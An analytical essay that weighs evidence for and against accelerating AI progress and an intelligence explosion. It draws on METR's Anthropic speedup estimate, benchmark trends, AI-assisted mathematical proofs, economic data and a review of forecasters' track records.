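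Acceleration compounds only if the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by about 15%. Naam doubts that the loop is anywhere near that strong.

METR's figures allow a rough test of the one-year forecast. Anthropic went from its old pace to twice that pace while making about two years' worth of progress, as measured at the old pace. Three continuations are possible:

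- **The same amount of progress doubles the pace each time.** The next two years' worth takes 12 months, the following two take six, and then three. The whole series finishes in two years.
- **Each doubling takes twice as much progress as the last.** The next doubling takes four years' worth of progress and the one after that eight, so each lasts 24 months. The pace reaches 8 after four years, but it never runs away.
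- **The pace stays at 2.** Ten years' worth of progress takes five years.

To finish in one year, the pace would have to double with every year's worth of progress, so that successive years' worth took six months, then three months, then six weeks, and so on. That feedback is twice as strong as the past year suggests on this crude reading. Feedback that strong is possible, because AI's contribution seems to have grown mostly towards the end of the year, and a feedback loop that began late must have been stronger than the annual average. But the non-AI factors in late 2025 would have produced part of the acceleration without any feedback, which suggests that the feedback was weaker.

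The capability index isn't yet enough to tell these cases apart. METR's main result is a single change of slope, from a slower trend to a faster one. If progress were compounding, the line would keep bending upwards, and a year of scores from a handful of models is too little to show whether it does. Even a steady line at the new slope would be evidence that AI's help is growing, because Cotra is right that it has to grow just to hold the faster pace.

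*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding counts against the third continuation, in which the pace stays at 2. But Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked for the ones that worry sceptics most, such as a shortage of compute for large experiments.

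## Signs of acceleration in science and the economy

People outside Anthropic can't check most of the evidence behind METR's estimate that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as before. They can look at the test scores of released models, the pace of discovery by people and machines, and economic growth. Test scores are rising faster and some kinds of discovery have sped up, but growth in world output hasn't.

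### Test scores of released models

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising 90% faster since April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models. Since OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

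Cunningham and colleagues treat each point on the index as about 15% more effective compute, so a rise of 14 points a year is roughly a sevenfold gain. A straight line on this index therefore already means exponential growth, and an intelligence explosion would make the line bend upwards.

Growth in index scores sped up in 2024 and hasn't clearly sped up again. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, so steady growth of 14 points a year would lead to a score of about 165 two years later. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which led the index around that time, scored 166. Scores near the top are uncertain by about 3 points either way, so a recent acceleration would be visible only if it were large or had lasted a while.

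In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight possible curves to the earlier data, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on three of four measures. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data couldn't show whether the pace had changed once or kept increasing.

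The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It is based on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. High scores there don't guarantee good work elsewhere, since the two models that led the index in November still fell short of the standard Hong applied to Epoch's staff.

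Progress has sped up more for Anthropic's released models than for the field as a whole. In Epoch AI's table of scores, Anthropic's models gained about 8 points in the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, or 11 points a year, and then 12.5 points in the six and a half months to Claude Fable 5, or 23 points a year. This increase roughly matches METR's twofold figure. But Opus 4.5 was 3 points behind Google's best model at release, so about a quarter of the later gain was catching up.

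### From school mathematics to the Riemann hypothesis

According to the rough chronology in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could solve hardly any high-school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

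In September OpenAI resolved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The proof shows that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents found the proof using a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

The agents took 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, according to the company's account, which Willison quotes. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If 500,000 tokens equal a researcher's working day, as Chan and colleagues assume, the agents did about a thousand working years of research in under four days. One mathematician might have needed less time than that, since much of a large group's work is duplicated or leads nowhere.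 By the same researchers' estimate of OpenAI's computing power, 130 billion tokens is little more than 1% of what the company could generate in one day, although an unreleased model may take more computing power to run than most.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 Claude tried to prove it and failed, although Anthropic reported that the attempt had unintentionally produced a new result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

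Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers certified it within about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that it proves exactly the standard formal statement of the hypothesis and that several independently written checkers accept it. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

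In about two years, AI went from struggling with school mathematics competitions to proving theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove. Bostrom argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein might be easy for AI to cross, and in mathematics, crossing it took months or years rather than decades. This doesn't show that AI was improving itself, because companies also greatly increased their training compute over the same period, and mathematics suits reinforcement learning.

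The number of famous problems solved by AI went from none to several in six months, a jump that would have been hard to predict from the capability index. Ability climbed steadily over that period, and GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score of 170 is only 4 points above its overall score, a gap equal to less than four months of progress at the current rate. This fits Gwern Branwen's objection to Christiano's use of smooth trends. A nearly complete proof doesn't settle a conjecture, so steady progress in ability can produce a sudden run of results.

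People may also have been closer to these proofs than the headlines suggest. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, were working on a rival Navier-Stokes proof when OpenAI announced its own. Williams also reports that mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. If his proof is correct, AI reached the result only slightly before a person working without it.

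Patel expects AI research to follow the same course as mathematics. Ord had objected that AI systems show very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a method works. He also argues that many advances combine existing ideas, and reports one researcher's view that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

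The main weakness in the comparison is that a computer can usually check a proof with little computation, while testing whether a new training method works in the largest models can take a very expensive training run. Skill at mathematics could still help with the parts of AI research that have quick, clear tests, and some of those parts have public records.

### Discovery outside the laboratories

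In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes of pace in such records. They found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software security flaws, a likely one in mathematics and no clear one in algorithms. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the researchers warn that some mistakes probably remain.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Annual rate (2025 = 1) | 2026 flaws credited to AI |
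|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 | 15 |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts data | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 | 26 |

The share of cURL flaws rated "low severity" fell from 7 of 9 to 22 of 36, so the extra flaws aren't just trivial ones. But the harm from these discoveries has grown more slowly than their number. In the first half of 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more disclosed flaws than in the previous six months and only 10% more flaws that attackers had exploited. That gap may shrink, since attackers sometimes exploit a flaw months or years after it is disclosed.

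Progress in mathematics is harder to measure. Researchers posted 743 new papers in combinatorics in July 2026, up from 377 in January, but paper counts are a poor measure of discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers didn't seem to contain more results than before, and that output per author had grown mostly because teams had become larger.

Lists of open problems are a better measure, although most are too short to show a trend. Mathematicians resolved 13 of Ben Green's 100 open problems between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. In about the first eight months of 2026, people and AI systems resolved two more and half of another. The study predates the largest results. Mathematicians resolved only one Millennium problem in the first 26 years of the prize, and then AI helped resolve two more within three months.

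Cunningham and Rush examined seven long-running records of progress in algorithms. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, and the pace has not changed recently. Four annual releases of Gurobi, a program for solving optimisation problems, brought speed gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%.

Two of the records come from AI research. In one, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, the five contributions credited to AI account for only a small share of the total improvement. In the other, an AI system cut the time to train an image classifier by about 23%, but earlier records had brought gains of similar size.

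Cunningham and Rush call the lack of acceleration in algorithms "somewhat of a puzzle". One possible explanation is that companies have spent heavily on finding security flaws. Another is secrecy, since a company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason not to share it. Anthropic has also limited how much its public models help with developing leading AI systems. The public record is therefore compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic. But secrecy explains little about the results of the language-model contest, where anyone with a new idea can claim a record. Those results are modest evidence against Patel's expectation that AI research will soon follow mathematics, at least with the models available in August.

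### "Sixty years" without an explosion

In November 2025, El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the intelligence explosion was still pure speculation sixty years after Good described it. No system had kept improving itself without people. In self-improvement experiments, modest gains had levelled off after a cycle or two, and human researchers had devised every major new architecture. Progress was also becoming more expensive. Yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the annual gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

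The MMLU figures are weak evidence of diminishing returns, because no model can score above 100% and gains have to shrink as models approach it. The Epoch index, which includes harder tests, began rising faster during the same period. El Louadi also presents a graph of smooth AI progress, but he calculated it from the growth of training compute, using a fixed relationship between compute and performance, so it couldn't have shown an acceleration caused by better algorithms.

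The sixty years that have passed without an intelligence explosion are also weaker evidence against Good's argument than they seem. His argument is about what happens once machines can design better machines, and for nearly all of that time no machine could do much useful AI research. Similarly, physicists couldn't have ruled out Fermi's reactor just because smaller piles of uranium had failed to sustain a chain reaction.

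El Louadi's claim that people controlled every stage of the research is now out of date. Patel cites a report by Anthropic that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, with people still involved. El Louadi is still right about the intelligence explosion itself, because nobody has yet observed AI progress that keeps accelerating without a growing supply of chips and money.

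### Output, productivity and revenue

The world economy shows no sign of takeoff. Output grew by a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund, and US labour productivity grew by roughly 2% to 3% a year. At its current growth rate, world output would rise by about 14% in four years, whereas Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires it to double in that time. Even if growth jumped to 19% a year at the start of 2027 and stayed there, output would not double until the end of 2030.

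AI companies' revenue growth is accelerating. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, a pace Todd thought it couldn't keep up because there wasn't enough compute to serve so many customers.

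The growth rate of total revenue can rise even if no company's does. Suppose one company earns $9 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up a growing share of the total. Todd attributes the acceleration mainly to Anthropic's growing share and doubts that its growth rate will last.

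Revenue can grow this quickly without visibly affecting world output because it starts small. If AI added $100 billion a year to a $100 trillion economy and that contribution tripled annually, it would add 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second, and more than 5 in the fourth. However, revenue overstates AI's contribution to output, since customers may spend money on AI that they would otherwise have spent on something else.

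### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic effects of AI will take decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to use the products well. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to reorganise buildings and work around electric motors. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes can be deadly, regulators and users also want evidence that a system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

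Revenue growth since then suggests that customers can start paying for AI very quickly, but it doesn't show that they have reorganised their work around it, which takes longer.

Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation is the basis for most models of AI research, emphasises "weak links". If an economy needs many different tasks and one can't easily replace another, the tasks that machines can't do limit total output. In a simple version, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks and unlimited AI labour for the automated ones:

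output after automation = output before ÷ (1 − share of tasks automated)

The automated share of the economy weights each task by how much the economy spent on it before automation. Automating 2% of the economy raises output by about 2%, automating a third raises it by 50%, and doubling it requires automating half.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti applied a much fuller model to the history of American automation in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They project that faster automation will make output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would be if growth did not accelerate. The projection is a good guide if AI spreads through the economy roughly as earlier machines did, which people who expect a fast takeoff doubt.

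Neither argument gives much reason to expect slow adoption inside the companies that make AI, because they don't have to wait for hospitals or banks to use it. Weak links such as limited compute for experiments can still hold back their research. But slow adoption elsewhere is mainly a reason to expect a slow impact takeoff, and AI could become superintelligent before it had much effect on economic statistics.

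Weak links can also make economic effects arrive late and then quickly. In this example, AI takes over more of the economy each year, and output follows the simple formula above:

| Year | Share of tasks automated | Output (before AI = 100) | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 102 | 2% |
| 2 | 10% | 111 | 9% |
| 3 | 30% | 143 | 29% |
| 4 | 60% | 250 | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 500 | 100% |

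This would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because output more than doubles in the first four years and doesn't double within a single year until the fifth. Adoption this fast would be extraordinary, and construction and regulation would probably slow it down. Even at this pace, measured growth in the first year would be only two percentage points higher, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary boom.

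## Expert surveys, forecasts and their track record

Economic statistics would show a takeoff only after it was well under way, and AI companies hold most of the measurements that might show one earlier. So researchers have also asked informed people what they expect. Some earlier predictions are now old enough to compare with events.

Older surveys mostly asked when advanced AI would arrive. In a 2023 survey of academic AI researchers, the median date for AGI was 2047, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). But the answers were very different depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it had a given probability. A date for AGI also doesn't show how quickly superintelligence would follow.

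### Interviews with AI researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked for other businesses or nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

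Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then takes over AI research. They agreed much less about what would follow. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth. Compute was the constraint they mentioned most often.

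Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the former to be harder for AI. Two thought AI would generate plenty of ideas but struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Company researchers said they had seen one objection after another turn out to be wrong. One academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers acknowledged that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. The company researchers' experience with the technology is a reason to give their views more weight, but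 this self-selection counts against doing so.

The sample is too small and unusual to show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk probably took the subject more seriously than those who didn't. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. The contrast between companies and universities may be more informative than the totals, though it compares only seven people with nine.

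One company researcher proposed a 40-hour METR time horizon as a milestone and guessed that reaching it might take five more doublings. At the seven-month doubling time METR had published that spring, this would have taken almost three years. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in little more than one year. However, METR's tasks are easier to check than the autonomous research projects that some interviewees associated with that length of time.

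### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of much faster progress. The superforecasters had exceptional records on general forecasting questions but weren't AI specialists.

The main question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

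Both groups also gave forecasts assuming that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median then rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. The experts raised their forecasts much more when asked to assume that a panel of specialists would agree AI could replace human researchers. In that case they thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained far more sceptical.

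The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the effects on society. They considered four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration of AI progress. Superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such rapid change, so they doubted a fast impact takeoff even where they accepted a fast capabilities takeoff.

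METR calls the results only suggestive. With so few participants, one or two people can shift a median, and on several questions the answers differed by several orders of magnitude. But the main question has a clear deadline, because the last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027. METR's later finding of doubled progress at Anthropic doesn't settle that question, because it covers one company and uses a more recent baseline.

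### The September 2026 position paper

Chan and colleagues assembled much of the evidence on automated AI research, but their paper is mainly an appeal to governments. *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reported its release on 28 September. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern AI. Four list an AI developer as an employer: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic and the University of Virginia; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

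They claim that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years, and that this could trigger an intelligence explosion. They want governments to require reports on how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to slow or constrain the process, and prepare institutions for its effects.

The paper is more cautious than its author list might suggest. It calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and says productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though they are probably getting close. Its most striking figure, a tenfold acceleration within about a year and a half, applies only after full automation and only if no other bottleneck appears. The paper gives no probability or date for an explosion, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

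The signatures show that senior people at leading companies take the possibility seriously. They add little to the evidence, since the paper cites the same few studies as most other work on the subject, some of them written by its co-author Tom Davidson. Company employees may gain from making AI sound powerful, but here they also ask for audits and ways to pause their own employers' work.

### Patel and Erdil

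Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expected it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He calls this superintelligence, although it is a lower standard than greatly exceeding those experts.

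Patel's main reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which he sees as a preview of its progress in AI research. A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that AI can improve its score on a measure only after someone has defined one that it can't game, and that defining the measure is most of the work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests several measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel adds that improvements tend to spread beyond the task they were made for. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

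Wu also doubted that AI could simply automate the production of training data. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, had compared data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in models' initial training than better designs did. Most of the data improvements came from better filtering and from artificially generated text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. This is a good answer to Wu's doubt for initial training, but it is less convincing for professional skills where the useful data comes from slow experiments or from watching people work.

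Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which OpenAI released about six years apart. Davidson and Houlden's simulations suggest that progress six times as fast is quite possible but far from certain.

Forecasts vary widely among the people Patel has talked to. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the leading gradualist of the 2021 debate, who has since joined OpenAI's board. *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), a Chinese news report by 张, describes a discussion with John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines.

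| Forecaster | Forecast in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Christiano | 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development |
| Kokotajlo | more than 50% chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Erdil | about 20% chance of the same event; median of 2040 for full automation |
| Schulman | AI surpasses top experts at all computer-based intellectual work in perhaps three to four years |
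| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 |

Erdil and Patel disagree mainly about what better AI can achieve with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Patel thinks automated researchers would keep finding large improvements. Erdil accepts that they might, but thinks the evidence justifies only a 10% to 20% chance of this in the next three years. Kokotajlo expects that once AI has automated the research, current weaknesses such as needing too much data will disappear fairly quickly.

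Estimates of the returns to research effort fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration, and studies of compute also reach conflicting conclusions. Erdil is therefore right that this evidence doesn't support great confidence in an explosion, though it doesn't support great confidence in a long wait either. He isn't very confident of a long wait, since he gives a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029. Evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't would raise that to 50%. He and Kokotajlo agreed that their views didn't differ hugely.

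Christiano's forecast shows that calling takeoff "gradual" now implies little about when superintelligence will arrive. By his own test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Output is growing by only about 3% a year, so if superintelligence arrived within a year and output doubled the year after, there would be no time for the four-year doubling. His scenario would count as slow only if the economy took several more years to respond.

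### Scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* examines predictions from the two men's debate about fifteen years after it began. Its author looked for disagreements on which strong evidence had since appeared, and found these five the easiest to judge:

| Question | Who did better |
|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising approach to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
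| Would AI arrive before software copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who thought so |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson, who thought so |
| Would improvements to one project's AI help other projects? | Hanson, who thought so |
| Did progress depend much more on algorithms than on compute? | Hanson, who doubted it |

Yudkowsky was most wrong about compute. He had estimated that a mind about as intelligent as a person's could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996. But AI progress since 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computing power. The author concludes that Hanson did slightly better overall.

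Some readers disagreed with the scoring. One would have scored the question about sharing in Yudkowsky's favor, because language models can learn from one another's outputs but can't easily exchange their internal knowledge. Another thought Yudkowsky was clearly right about very general designs and about AI arriving soon, and Hanson was clearly right about compute, huge investments and large projects that sell their output to the world.

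Hanson's success on shared improvements is evidence against a local takeoff. But none of the five questions tests how fast a takeoff would be, because AI was doing very little AI research when the author scored them.

### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A reader later reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

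Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. If the bet was a fair test of their views, someone who had thought the two views equally likely to be right should now favour Yudkowsky's by 2 to 1. If AI had failed, that person's confidence in Christiano's view would have risen only from 50% to 52%.

Christiano had written that an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that bursts of engineering effort matter more than smooth growth in the scale of AI systems. He planned a smaller change if AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, which is what happened in 2025.

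But Christiano also thought the bet was a poor test of gradual progress. There was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in mathematical proof, so his theory allowed for a jump in that field. Luck also played a part. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The result is therefore modest evidence that AI was improving faster than Christiano expected, and weaker evidence about takeoff.

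### *AI 2027* and other recent forecasts

Lifland and Kokotajlo first graded *AI 2027* in February 2026 and found that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. At 75%, everything in the forecast would take a third longer, counting from its publication in April 2025. The superhuman coder would then arrive in about November 2027 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence in April 2029 instead of April 2028. This calculation assumes that the takeoff itself would slow in the same proportion, which can't be tested with measurements from 2025.

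*AI 2027 tracker* followed 53 of the scenario's predictions for a year. It rated 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track and only four as behind. Another 13 were starting to emerge, and nine weren't yet testable. The success rate is 51% across all the predictions and 87% across those with a clear verdict.

The measure most relevant to takeoff was how much AI sped up research, and on this the scenario did badly at first. One of its creators, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, attributed part of the shortfall to a starting estimate that was too high, which the group had made before METR found that AI was slowing developers down in early 2025. The first year's results would have been a poor guide to what followed, since by November 2026 METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was higher than nearly all of the group's newer forecasts had allowed for.

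Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed predictions about the previous 18 months and found that most forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster would have done well by assuming that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

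People who follow AI closely have underestimated its progress more than once. Cotra found by February 2026 that forecasts made the month before were much too conservative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how two new models exceeded its author's expectations. The author then raised those expectations, and the models' successors exceeded them too.

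Repeated underestimates of AI progress are a good reason to expect faster progress than a cautious forecaster would predict. They also weaken the case for preferring the superforecasters' 8% to the experts' 20% in METR's pilot. But these errors all come from one short period, and they concern how capable AI would be by a given date. A forecaster who badly underestimated the models of 2026 could still be right that a shortage of compute will prevent an intelligence explosion.

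### Forecasts that separate fast from slow

Benchmark predictions do little to settle the dispute. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later predicted AI's 2025 results slightly more accurately, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, and Erdil could therefore agree about next year's scores and still differ by decades about when AI would transform the economy.

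Before Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on the olympiad bet, Yudkowsky named three developments he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, and world output doubling in the space of four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect programmers to earn that much, and he didn't expect a $10 trillion training run until after people had faced the main dangers from AI, so the doubling of output was the only one of the three on which they clearly disagreed.

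Astral Codex Ten reported that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's version of that prediction a 69% chance of being right, slightly less than before the debate. The prediction is still unresolved and may remain so until a takeoff is almost over. To settle it a little earlier, Christiano offered to concede if world output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before.

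It should be possible to check forecasts about AI research itself sooner. The question in METR's pilot about a threefold acceleration will be settled by the start of 2029, though a yes wouldn't show whether progress jumped or accelerated smoothly. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029, and *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* still lists that prediction as pending.

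Kokotajlo and Erdil's disagreement about whether an explosion will happen before 2029 would be a better test than the olympiad bet. If we take Kokotajlo's probability as 50% and Erdil's as 20%, an explosion would favour Kokotajlo's view by 2.5 to 1, and its absence would favour Erdil's by 1.6 to 1. Erdil also predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Those predictions wouldn't help much to distinguish the two views, because someone who expects superintelligence that year would expect those things too.
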